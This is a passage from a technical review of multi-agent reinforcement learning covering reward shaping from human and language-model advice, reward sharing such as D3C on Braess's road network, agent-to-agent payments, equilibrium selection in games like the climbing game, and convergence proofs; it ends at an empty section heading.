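Repeated advice helped. In another comparison in the paper, M3HF reached a return of 164.8 on the same task after only 400 of the 1,000 training iterations. It also won more often than standard methods in simulated five-a-side football, where the human advice included telling players to run into space. However, more detailed knowledge does not automatically make a better reward. The last row of the table shows that a crude hand-written bonus eventually came close to the lower of the two M3HF figures, while a more careful bonus, given only for chopping an ingredient after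 bringing it to the knife, reached just 33.8.

M3HF's name refers to feedback of "mixed quality", but its test of bad advice was mild. In every round, the researchers told the agents that they had completed the task and had nothing to improve. The team finished slightly below agents that received no advice. This shows that the system can tolerate empty praise, but it leaves open whether the system can cope with confident but wrong instructions, such as sending the chefs to the wrong counter. A theorem in the paper limits the loss from bad advice, but the limit includes a factor of 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at the discount factor in the experiments, so it rules out very little.

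M3HF uses the original task reward to evaluate everything, as does the search for mixing weights by Durugkar and colleagues. If a user asks the chefs to stay out of the way and deliveries slow down, the method treats the request as a mistake.

### Language models as advisers

Wang and colleagues also had a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, give feedback in place of a person. Its suggestions were vague, such as "improve coordination", and the team gained little from them. The model dates from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

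More recent work uses the language model more narrowly. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) wrote five features by hand for each task, such as how well the team covers its landmarks and how often agents crowd each other. A small language model turns an operator's instruction, such as "avoid collisions", into weights on those features, and the weighted sum serves as the potential.

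Problems arise when the weights change during training. If a state has a potential of 10 when the agent enters it and 4 when it leaves, the agent gains 10 but loses only 4, keeping a reward of 6 that it did nothing to earn. In a landmark task, teams without hints succeeded 74.4% of the time, while teams whose weights kept changing succeeded only 15.2% of the time. The hints were about 5% of the task reward, so they did not simply outweigh it. When the weights changed gradually, success rose to 86.7%.

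Devlin and Kudenko had already studied changing potentials in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). The remedy is to record a state's potential on entry and reuse it on exit. This restores the cancellation but doesn't solve a second problem that Keddouri and colleagues identify. Their agents keep relearning from up to 5,000 stored episodes, whose rewards reflect the instructions that applied at the time. When an operator changes the instructions, the team therefore learns from inconsistent sets of instructions at once.

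Hints help more when the team does poorly without them. In a foraging task where unaided teams succeeded 0.1% of the time, gradually changing hints raised success to 95.9%. In a StarCraft battle that unaided teams already won 98.8% of the time, hints could raise the win rate by at most 1.2 percentage points.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) uses a language model to repair faulty bonuses. In its Overcooked kitchen, one chef can reach the ingredients and must pass them across a counter to the other, who cooks. The game's standard bonus for putting an ingredient in the pot goes only to the cook, so the supplier earns nothing for passing the ingredient. The chefs did not learn to cooperate with this bonus, but they did when they split it equally. When each agent learns from its own reward, an expert may thus be right about which step matters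 and still prevent teamwork by rewarding the wrong agent. If the algorithm pools the rewards, it makes no difference who receives the bonus.

The method measures which actions a reward encourages, or who receives credit for joint work, and passes the results to the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which rewrites the reward's code. In all three test tasks, the repaired rewards beat every alternative, including those the same model produced with the same tools but without the measurements. Much of the expertise still came from people, because Urgun and Gungor designed the measurements for each task and decided, for example, which soups count as valid.

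### How wrong can the advice be?

Experiments with single agents test poor advice more directly. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) found that advice helped clearly when the adviser's uncertainty was low or moderate, and helped less as uncertainty grew. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), some advice from language models made an agent move in loops or alternate between the same few actions. The researchers then wrote good and bad advice by hand to imitate this range of quality. On two simple tasks, agents ended up with similar results whether they started with good or bad advice. This fits the theory that a single learner can recover from a bad start, but Devlin and Kudenko's misleading potentials show why a team may not recover.

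The practical case would be convincing if named specialists, such as traffic engineers or grid operators, shaped the rewards of a working system and then judged the result. Devlin and colleagues cite uses of difference rewards in air and road traffic management, but these concern credit assignment, not specialists' advice. Most of the experiments with hints and advice used games, and the researchers usually wrote the hints themselves. Wang and colleagues do not say who advised their chefs.

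In *Preference Learning on the Execution of Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes study a setting closer to a workplace, in which a robot helps a person assemble a toolbox. The designer supplies the knowledge of how to build the box, and the user supplies preferences by correcting the robot when it makes a choice they dislike. The robot adds what it learns from these corrections to its existing estimate of how good each choice is for the task. In simulation, the user wanted an uncluttered workspace and preferred to receive each part as late as possible. After about ten assemblies the robot made almost no mistakes, and it still learned the preference when the user left 40% of its mistakes uncorrected. The method defines a preference as a choice among equally good ways of doing the task, so it does not account for a user who would accept a slower assembly for a tidier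 bench.

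## The case for self-interested agents that share rewards

All the approaches so far start from something the whole group should achieve, such as building a house, catching prey or delivering a salad. But many people whose machines interact have no such shared task. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars. Commuters want to shorten their own journey to work, not the city's average journey. Rewarding every car for lowering that average would misrepresent what the passengers want.

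Reward sharing starts from the passengers' own goals. Each agent keeps its passenger's reward and also receives part of the other agents' rewards or losses. Nobody has to write a reward for the group, because other people's preferences replace the common task. The designer can then look for the smallest share that stops the agents from interfering with one another.

### A new road that makes everyone late

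*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) uses a small road network to show why selfish agents need correction. Four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E take 10 minutes for each car on them, so if all four cars use one of these roads, each takes 40 minutes to cross it. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 2 × 10 + 45 = 65 minutes.

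Then a new road opens from A to B that takes no time to drive. A driver who goes from S to A to B to E replaces a 45-minute road with one that takes at most 40 minutes, so the new route is quicker whatever the others do. All four drivers take it, and each now needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would need 85 minutes. Traffic researchers call this Braess's paradox and have observed it in real road networks.

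For costs, the price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. With the new road it is 320/260, or about 1.23, and without the road it is 1, which means no loss.

Sharing changes the equilibrium. Suppose each car gives some weight to its own passenger's commute and divides the rest equally among the other three passengers. If drivers don't choose their routes at random, the arithmetic gives three outcomes:

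| Weight on own passenger | Routes at equilibrium | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| More than 67% | All four use the new road | 80 minutes |
| Between 31% and 67% | Two use the new road, one takes each old route | 67.5 minutes |
| Less than 31% | Two take each old route | 65 minutes |

Cars that put 25% of their weight on their own passenger would all have the same reward, so the best outcome requires nearly complete sharing. But cars that put half their weight on their own passenger already achieve five sixths of the possible saving. All four passengers arrive earlier than before, two after 60 minutes and two after 75. This is a strong argument for reward sharing, at least in this network, although in some others a little altruism makes traffic worse.

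### How D3C finds the shares

Working out these weights by hand requires knowing the whole game. D3C, short for "decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise", lets the agents learn them. Each agent *i* has an original loss *fᵢ*, such as its passenger's commute, and controls row *i* of a sharing matrix *A*. The entry *Aᵢⱼ* is the share of agent *i*'s loss that goes to agent *j*. Agent *j* then learns to minimise its mixed loss:

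*fⱼᴬ = A₁ⱼ · f₁ + A₂ⱼ · f₂ + … + Aₙⱼ · fₙ*

No share in the matrix is negative, so no agent gains directly from another's loss. Each row adds up to 1, so sharing leaves the total loss unchanged. Suppose two agents have losses of 60 and 75, the lengths of their passengers' commutes in minutes. Agent 1 keeps 80% of its loss and passes on 20%, while agent 2 keeps 60% and passes on 40%. Agent 1's mixed loss is 48 + 30 = 78, agent 2's is 12 + 45 = 57, and the total is still 135. The matrix changes only what the agents try to minimise, so the first passenger's commute still takes 60 minutes.

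Ideally, the agents would choose shares that minimise the price of anarchy. Calculating it means finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium, which is infeasible in most games. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the straight line between the agents' current strategies and the strategies they would have after one more learning step. On that line, the price of anarchy is at most the largest of the agents' individual estimates:

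*ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log fᵢᴬ + ‖∇ᵢfᵢᴬ‖² / (μ̄ · fᵢᴬ))*

Here Δt is the size of the learning step. The first term inside the brackets is the proportional rate at which agent *i*'s mixed loss grows. The second depends on how strongly the agent's own strategy affects that loss, and it shrinks as the designer picks a larger constant μ̄. Without the second term, an agent whose loss rises from 65 to 66 in one step has an estimate of 66/65, or about 1.015. An agent whose loss falls has an estimate of 1. The bound requires positive losses and small steps, and it ignores errors of order Δt².

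The agents then adjust their shares with a simplified version of this estimate:

*Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η · ∇[max(0, dfᵢᴬ/dt + ε) + ν · D(eᵢ ‖ Aᵢ)]*

The learning rate is η, and ε is a constant that replaces the second term of the bound. *D* measures how far the agent's shares have moved from complete self-interest, and ν sets the penalty for moving. If ε and ν are zero, an agent keeps its shares while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. In the road network, a driver delayed by others crowding the road can pass part of the delay on to them, which gives them a reason to take another road. Gemp and colleagues compare the rule to "win-stay, lose-shift", a successful strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

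The simplified rule drops the logarithm so that it can handle negative losses. This also avoids an oddity of the price of anarchy, which changes when the same amount is added to every loss. If every commute ended with an extra hour's walk, the price of anarchy would fall from 1.23 to 140/125, or 1.12, although the new road would waste just as much time.

Calculating the gradient can require differentiating through every other agent's loss, which is impractical in large groups and impossible if agents only see reward numbers. For ordinary reinforcement learning, D3C uses trial and error instead. Each agent repeats these steps:

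1. Make a small random change to its shares.
2. Keep the new shares for a random number of training steps, while all agents broadcast their rewards and learn from their own mixtures.
3. Compare its average return with the average in the previous trial.
4. If the return fell, move the shares in the opposite direction to the random change. Otherwise leave them alone.

Gemp and colleagues relaxed the fourth step for three of the larger games by setting ε to 100, so agents kept adjusting their shares unless their returns were rising very fast.

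### What sharing achieved

On the road network, D3C brought the average commute close to the 65-minute optimum, while selfish learners settled at 80 minutes. It also shortened commutes on average across 1,000 random networks with the same paradox. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it lowered the price of anarchy to 1, even in a version where selfish play made the total loss ten times as high as necessary.

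The larger games gave more varied results. In Coins, an agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its own colour. D3C agents came close to the best total, though they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again. In a five-player version of Cleanup, agents trained on the total reward always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned the river and earned nothing. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned something. In HarvestPatch, D3C improved on selfish learning, but slowly.

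Agents can share rewards selectively. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election with two parties of two candidates each, in which negative advertising within a party hurts that party's chances. Each candidate eventually kept about 46% of its own loss, passed about 46% to its party colleague and gave about 4% to each rival. The agents formed teams while the parties kept competing, whereas a common reward would have eliminated that competition.

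*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) measures how selfish agents can remain while still cooperating. Seven agents first learned to play selfishly, then shared a growing portion of their rewards equally with the others. In a game that calls for restraint in harvesting apples, total reward rose from 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup, agents could keep about 25%. Under a common reward, each agent would keep only 14% of its own rewards, so agents in these games could give their own reward two or two and a half times as much weight as any other agent's.

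When Willis and colleagues trained new agents at these levels, partial sharing did better than a common reward in both games. They suggest that partial sharing makes credit assignment easier. In a third game, about mushrooms, sharing slightly worsened results, because selfish agents that planned far enough ahead already had reason to cooperate. *SocialJax* (2025), which introduces a newer collection of such games, found that agents needed some reward exchange in every environment it tested.

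### Why no method can promise everything

Gemp and colleagues wanted their method to have four properties: behaviour is efficient, the budget balances (no reward is created or destroyed), agents have reason to join, and the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium. They cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem as proof that no mechanism can have all four at once.

The original 1983 theorem is narrower and concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 60 to the buyer and 55 to the seller, so a sale would create 5 of value. The buyer may get a better price by claiming a lower value, and the seller by claiming a higher one. If they claim 52 and 58, they miss a worthwhile sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no set of rules can ensure at once that all worthwhile sales happen, that each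 side does best by being honest, that neither side expects to lose by taking part, and that no outside money is needed.

Designers therefore have to give something up. The well-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism achieves efficient behaviour by taxing the participants, but it destroys the money it collects. D3C keeps the budget balanced and tries to come close on the rest:

| Property | What D3C does | Status |
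|---|---|---|
| Balanced budget | Makes each agent's shares add up to 1 | Guaranteed |
| Efficiency | Lowers a local estimate of the price of anarchy | Observed in tests, with known failures |
| Reason to join | Starts each agent with 99% of its own loss | Observed in several games, proved in one |
| Equilibrium | Relies on the learning process | Proved under narrow conditions, observed on the road network |

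The agents can settle on an inefficient outcome because the estimate is local. In one small game, two agents that shared everything equally from the start could reach a total loss of −1, but from random starting points they got stuck at −0.75 three times out of seven.

The case for joining is also weaker than it looks, because an agent can pass on its loss without the recipient's permission. Gemp and colleagues liken this to stealing and acknowledge that a real market would let agents refuse. They tried a version in which agents volunteered to take on others' losses, but it made little progress in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The penalty for moving away from self-interest, which should protect each agent's original goal, was zero or tiny in their experiments.

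They proved that sharers beat selfish agents in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two out of ten players are selfish, each sharer loses about 8.1 and each selfish player loses at least 9. However, players in this game decide separately how to treat each opponent, so sharers can cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with selfish players. Sharers can't exclude selfish players this way when everyone benefits from the same river.

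D3C also has agents broadcast their rewards and doesn't check whether the reports are true. Economists usually call a mechanism "incentive compatible" when nobody gains by lying, but Gemp and colleagues use the term to mean that the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium.

### Goals other than the total

A city may care about more than total travel time. Kwon and colleagues asked whether reward sharing could steer agents towards any goal a designer chooses, including goals outside the weighted sums of users' own losses to which Roberts' theorem of 1979 limits honest mechanisms. They began with a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player *i* chooses a level of cooperation *xᵢ* between 0 and 1:

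- *ℓ₁ = x₁² + (x₂ − 1)²*
- *ℓ₂ = x₂² + (x₁ − 1)²*

Cooperating increases a player's own loss and reduces the other player's. Selfish players both choose 0 and lose 1 each, although they would lose only ½ each if both chose ½.

Now let player 1 pass a share *p* of its loss to player 2, and let player 2 pass a share *q* of its loss to player 1. Player 1 minimises *(1 − p)·ℓ₁ + q·ℓ₂*. Only two parts of this depend on *x₁*, so at the minimum

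*2(1 − p)·x₁ + 2q·(x₁ − 1) = 0*

The same calculation for player 2 completes the equilibrium:

- **x₁ = q / (1 − p + q)**
- **x₂ = p / (1 − q + p)**

A designer can steer the players to (0.2, 0.4) by setting *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1. Then *x₁* = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and *x₂* = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.

Other targets can't be reached. In the formula, *x₁* and *x₂* are each above ½ exactly when *p + q* is greater than 1, so both players end up above ½, both below it or both exactly on it. Reaching (0.2, 0.6) would require player 1 to pass on 180% of its loss and player 2 to pass on −20%, which the rules don't allow. Kwon and colleagues ran D3C on a grid of targets and found the same pattern. D3C got fairly close to the targets that sharing couldn't reach, with larger errors for those further from the reachable region.

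Designers can reach every target in this game if they give up the balanced budget. Suppose player 1 still passes on 60% of its loss, while player 2 keeps 40%, passes on 10% and drops the remaining 50%. The equilibrium is then exactly (0.2, 0.6). Kwon and colleagues call this "money burning". Player 2's user still suffers the full loss, but the agents ignore half of it, and a designer would have to justify this to the user.

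Sharing fails when the players' interests are directly opposed. In the game with losses *x₁·x₂* and *−x₁·x₂*, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Balanced sharing multiplies both losses by the same number, so the players still move at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. They circle it and, with any finite step size, drift outwards. For example, selfish players with a step size of 0.1 move from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), which is slightly further from the equilibrium. Burning part of the losses helps only if the shares keep changing.

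Sharing rewards can't redirect agents whose rewards are identical, because any mixture of identical rewards is the same reward, at most scaled up or down. If a city gives all its cars the same reward for low average commutes and later decides to cut emissions, it has to write a new reward. If the cars still had different goals, the city could try recombining those instead. Individual preferences are therefore useful even to a designer who cares only about the group's goal.

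### Equality and emissions on the road

Kwon and colleagues tried several goals for the four drivers, including equal commute times and low emissions. For the emissions goal, each old route has one tree and the route with the new road has two. A route's emissions are its number of cars minus its number of trees, with a minimum of zero.

Emissions fall to zero when two cars use the new road and one takes each old route. The average commute is then 67.5 minutes (the middle row of the earlier table), which is 2.5 minutes longer than in the fastest arrangement. Commutes also become unequal, with two passengers traveling for 60 minutes and two for 75. Equality alone is a poor goal, because 80 minutes for everyone is as equal as 65.

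In ten runs, D3C generally did best on whichever goal it trained for. The one exception was average commute time, which was lower when the goal also included equality. Kwon and colleagues think the equality term helped the cars find the best solution. When D3C trained for equality or low emissions, it met the goal but commute times were longer.

A similar combination worked in a seven-player version of Cleanup. Agents trained for total reward plus equality collected about as much as agents with a common reward and divided it much more evenly. They also earned more on average alongside unfamiliar partners, including free riders, than agents trained specifically for those partners. But the agents harvested poorly when D3C optimized total reward alone, which is the goal it was designed for. There were only three runs, so luck may have played a part.

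The researchers chose all these goals themselves. Kwon and colleagues suggest learning the goal from human feedback in future work. Agents that share rewards can do without a common reward when the aim is only to lower the total, but for any other aim, someone has to specify the group's goal.

### Agents that pay each other

Agents could reward each other for particular actions instead of sharing a fixed part of all their rewards. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent an incentive function, a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to send them. The recipients learn from these rewards plus their own, then act again with their updated policies. The sender then adjusts its incentive function according to what it earned in this new round, minus the rewards it sent. It waits for the new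 round because a reward only changes behaviour after the recipient has learned from it.

In the paper's Escape Room game, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another gives up 1 to pull a lever. Ordinary learners failed to cooperate, while agents that could learn to give each other part of their reward came close to the best total of 9. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other ate the apples and gave the cleaner part of its reward. Gemp and colleagues later found that ordinary learners also did well in that version, so Escape Room is the better evidence for sharing rewards.

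These payments are more precise than D3C's shares but have weaker safeguards. A payment counts against the payer only when the payer adjusts its incentive function, so the system as a whole can create reward from nothing. Recipients cannot refuse a payment. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payer defected while the other cooperated. Excluding payments, the payer got 0 and the other got −3, whereas each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. The paper leaves open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others. Because the payments go to agents, a person whose agent cleans the river all day gains only if the payment is in money or something else that person values.

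Fixed payment levels can also fail when rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that learned payments often stopped producing cooperation when all rewards were rescaled, even though the dilemma stayed the same. Their agents exchange reward differences instead. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, the exchange swaps the two payoffs, so cooperating earns an agent more whatever the other does and however the rewards are scaled.

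This works only if agents report truthfully, and a false report can lead to the punishment of an agent that did nothing wrong. Like the mixing weight α, the exchange means little unless the rewards are on comparable scales, and the theory assumes that they all change scale together. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) avoids reports by having each agent estimate how others are doing from its own rewards, but finds that this recovers the benefits of seeing their true rewards only in some cases.

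Other recent experiments are simpler. In *History Matters* (2026), two agents took turns deciding whether to help each other and learned to refuse. When they could transfer money, they learned to pay for help and always helped. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) trained agents to act for people in a game with two equilibria. Adding a bonus made the agents reach the better one more often.

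Unrestricted payments can also reduce the group's total reward. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a lopsided game of Chicken. The best outcome for the group is for player 1 to swerve and player 2 to go straight, which gives them 1 and 2. If the roles are reversed, they get 2 and 0. Before the game, player 1 makes a binding promise to pay player 2 a sum of 20 if the better outcome occurs. Swerving is now so costly for player 1 that it will certainly go straight, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and pays nothing, while the group's total falls from 3 to 2.

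Geffner and colleagues propose letting players commit to small, capped payments over many rounds, continuing only while everyone agrees. Except in some degenerate cases, players can then reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves every player better off than at the original equilibrium. The theorem guarantees that suitable strategies exist and form an equilibrium, but not that learning agents will find them.

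## Do the agents settle into stable behaviour?

Stable behaviour can mean that no agent gains by deviating, that learning converges, or that the outcome survives a change of members or incentives. Whether learning agents settle down has a different answer for each of these three senses.

### More than one equilibrium

In the running example, a designer can make "both L" an equilibrium by giving the task a weight α above 0.5, but "both R" is an equilibrium at every weight. When both agents play R, an agent earns 2α + 3(1 − α) = 3 − α. It would earn only α by switching to L alone, and since α is at most 1, switching always lowers its reward. Even with a common reward, at α = 1, the agents may therefore settle on the worse outcome.

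Which route the agents settle on therefore depends on how they learn. Suppose each agent starts by choosing a route at random and then shifts towards whichever route earns more. When the partner chooses at random, L earns 2.5α on average and R earns 3 − 1.5α, so the agents move towards L only if α is above 0.75.

| Mixing weight α | Each agent's reward, both L | Each agent's reward, both R | Is "both L" an equilibrium? | Where the agents end up |
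|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | No | Both R |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 2.45 | Yes | Both R |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | Yes | Both R |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | Yes | Both L |

At a weight of 0.7, the agents end up at R, although each would do better at L and neither would gain by leaving it. In this game, agents that start at random need a weight 1.5 times the threshold that Durugkar and colleagues derived to reach L.

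Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if it is the safer choice when the partner might do anything. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) explains why learning algorithms drift towards such equilibria. In its version of the stag hunt, two agents get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets nothing and the other gets 3. Early in training the agents act almost at random, so A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5. Each agent then chooses B more often, which makes A even less attractive to the other.

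The same thing can happen in games with many steps. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), agents could forage alone or hunt together for a larger reward, and they converged on foraging. They moved towards hunting when a curriculum changed what they learned first.

The safer equilibrium can be very hard to leave. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) analyses a game in which two language-model agents each choose between QUERY, which has a cost, and LOCAL, the safer action. They get 0.55 each if both choose QUERY and 0.35 each if both choose LOCAL. If only one chooses QUERY, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. An agent therefore does better to choose QUERY only if it is more than 90% sure its partner will too. If the cost of QUERY rose from 0.10, its value in this example, to above 0.15, both agents would still do better if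 they both chose QUERY than if they both chose LOCAL, but each would gain by leaving the querying to the other.

### The climbing game

The standard test of whether learners find the best equilibrium is the climbing game, from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table.

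| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents have identical interests, but they start without the payoff table that would make the best outcome obvious. Against a partner that acts at random, A's three actions are worth −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and B's are worth −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so both agents begin by choosing action 3.

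From there, Claus and Boutilier's learners improved their payoff but did not reach 11. B found that action 2 earned 6 against A's action 3, and A then found that switching to action 2 as well earned 7. They stopped there because an agent that tries action 1 on its own gets −30. They could reach 11 only if both switched to action 1 at the same moment.

Claus and Boutilier compared agents that observed only their own actions and rewards with agents that also observed their partner's actions. In a simpler coordination game, the extra information helped only slightly. An agent might have learned that a reward of 11 was possible, but it still valued each action according to what its partner had usually done.

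Claus and Boutilier also proved that both types of agent almost surely converge to an equilibrium in repeated games with a common reward. The conditions are that learning slows down at a suitable rate, every agent keeps trying every action, and these trials become rarer over time. The proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents reach, and Claus and Boutilier warn that convergence can take too long to be useful in complicated games. Agents also have fewer chances to escape a poor habit as these trials become rarer.

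Not every learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested two policy-gradient methods on this game. In one, each agent learned to estimate values from its own experience. In the other, a shared "critic" that saw both agents' actions supplied the estimates during training. With each method, both agents ended up playing action 3, which is worth 5 but is not a Nash equilibrium, since B could get 6 by switching to action 2. Learning can settle there probably because agents that have almost stopped trying other actions get very little evidence about them.

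Exploration also makes it harder for larger teams to settle. If each agent tries a random action 5% of the time, at least one agent in a team of ten acts at random in about 40% of steps. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe how this can destroy a good policy. When an agent adapts to a teammate's random move as if it were a lasting change, its new behaviour unsettles the others.

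### Optimism as a remedy

An agent could instead judge each action by the best result it could lead to if the partner cooperated, which makes action 1 worth 11 in the climbing game. Claus and Boutilier tried this on a game with two equally good equilibria, where each agent gets 10 if both play action 1 or both play action 3, and a penalty if one plays 1 and the other plays 3. Agents that used only this rule did badly because they could not tell which equilibrium their partner was aiming for. When they also took their partner's past behaviour into account, they reached one of the best equilibria every time.

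Pareto Actor-Critic, the method of Christianos and colleagues, builds optimism into a modern algorithm. A network estimates the value of every combination of actions, and each agent learns as if the others will always respond in the way that is best for it. In the stag hunt, A is then worth 4 and B is worth 3, so the agents learn to choose A. The method found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-by-two games in which the agents share a favourite outcome, and in three larger games from the 1998 work. It also earned more reward than seven other algorithms in a varied set of games. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents, but an approximation that needs less computation came second in the games the researchers tested.

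In the running example, optimism would lead the agents to the better outcome, L, at α = 0.7, because L could earn each of them 2.8 and R at most 2.3. At α = 0.55 it would lead them to R, which both prefer once their own preferences count. If the agents had different favourite outcomes, each would act as if the others would give way, and the method could not choose between those outcomes.

Optimism is also risky when rewards are partly random. Suppose the reward of 7 in the climbing game were replaced by an even chance of 14 or 0. An agent that remembered only the best reward from each action would value that action at 14 and prefer it to the one worth 11. Matignon and colleagues use random versions of the game to test for this weakness.

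Designers could also let the agents read each other's programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the code of an agent's partner, writes the agent's policy as ordinary computer code that responds to it, and revises that policy according to the scores and any errors. The method solved several standard coordination games and a foraging task on a grid. An agent that can read its partner's plan runs much less risk of a −30 payoff. The approach suits a team with one designer better than agents from rival companies, which are unlikely to publish their code.

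Equilibrium selection remains a problem for methods without such access. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at safer outcomes.

### What the convergence proofs cover

The climbing game has no states to move between. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved a convergence result for games that do. A Markov game is a potential game if a single function Ψ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ and the others keep theirs,

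*Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Ψ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)*

from every starting state. (This potential describes joint policies, whereas the potentials that experts use as hints describe states.) Any game with a common reward qualifies, because the expected common reward itself can serve as Ψ.

In such a game, each agent can follow the gradient of its own reward without knowing what the others are doing. Every improvement by one agent acting alone also raises Ψ, so the agents cannot cycle through such improvements forever. Leonardos and colleagues proved that, after on the order of 1/ε² updates, the agents reach a point where none can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The proof assumes that all the agents use this method with small enough steps, know their gradients exactly, and store a separate probability for every action in every state. The paper also has a version for gradients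 estimated from experience, which needs many more samples. The theorem does not cover neural networks, which most of the teams described so far use.

The running example shows why convergence in a potential game can still disappoint. Each preference reward depends only on that agent's own route, so the mixed rewards have the potential

*Ψ = α · r_task + (1 − α) · (r_pref,1 + r_pref,2)*

With α = 0.7, the potential Ψ is 2.8 when both agents take L, 1.6 when they differ and 3.2 when both take R. Ψ is highest when both take R, although each agent earns only 2.3 there, compared with 2.8 when both take L. The two measures differ because Ψ includes the task reward only once, while the agents' total reward includes it once for each agent. Learning that increases Ψ therefore need not increase the agents' total reward, so the best-known way to guarantee convergence gives no reason to expect the best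 outcome.

Mixed rewards don't always form a potential game over many steps. An agent's action can change the state in which its partner acts next, which can change both the partner's preference reward and the task reward. Leonardos and colleagues show that a game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the game played in each state is a potential game on its own. Without a potential, learning may never settle, and in zero-sum games simple learners can drift away from the equilibrium.

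### Agents that adjust their concern for others

The mixing weights so far stay fixed while the agents learn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Socially-Aware Multiagent Learning*, let them change. In their method, SA-IGA, each of two agents follows the gradient of

*Vᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) · own reward + wᵢ · average of both rewards*

The weight *wᵢ*, called the social attitude, rises when the agent earns more than the average and falls when it earns less. At *wᵢ* = 0 the agent is selfish, and at *wᵢ* = 1 it counts both rewards equally.

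In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 to an agent and defecting is worth 5 − 2.5*w*, so the agent cooperates when *w* is above 0.8. If the partner defects, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.5*w*, so the agent defects when *w* is below 0.4. Li and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is stable when both agents' weights are above 0.8, and mutual defection when both are below 0.4. Other resting points exist, but a small disturbance moves the agents away from them.

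The result depends heavily on the weight the designer gives each agent at the start. In the equations, one agent's weight rises exactly as fast as the other's falls until one of them reaches 0 or 1, so the pair doesn't become more sociable overall. When Li and colleagues started both agents at 0.85, the practical version of their method, which estimates rewards from experience, reached mutual cooperation from all 20 randomly chosen starting policies.

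When two equilibria favour different agents, the outcome depends on the agents' starting policies. In one of the test games, the agents get 3 and 4 at one equilibrium and 4 and 3 at the other, and some runs ended at each.

Letting the weights change helps most against a selfish partner. The partner earns more than the average by exploiting the cooperative agent, whose weight then falls until the agent defects too. Agents with a fixed weight above 0.8 would go on cooperating and losing. Across 100 random two-player games, with payoffs ranked from 1 to 4, pairs using the practical method earned a combined 7.24, compared with 6.54 for an algorithm that aims for equilibrium and 6.50 for an earlier one designed for cooperation. The theory covers only two agents with two actions each, and it assumes that the agents know the game and each other's policies and learn in infinitely small steps.

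### What happens when the payments stop

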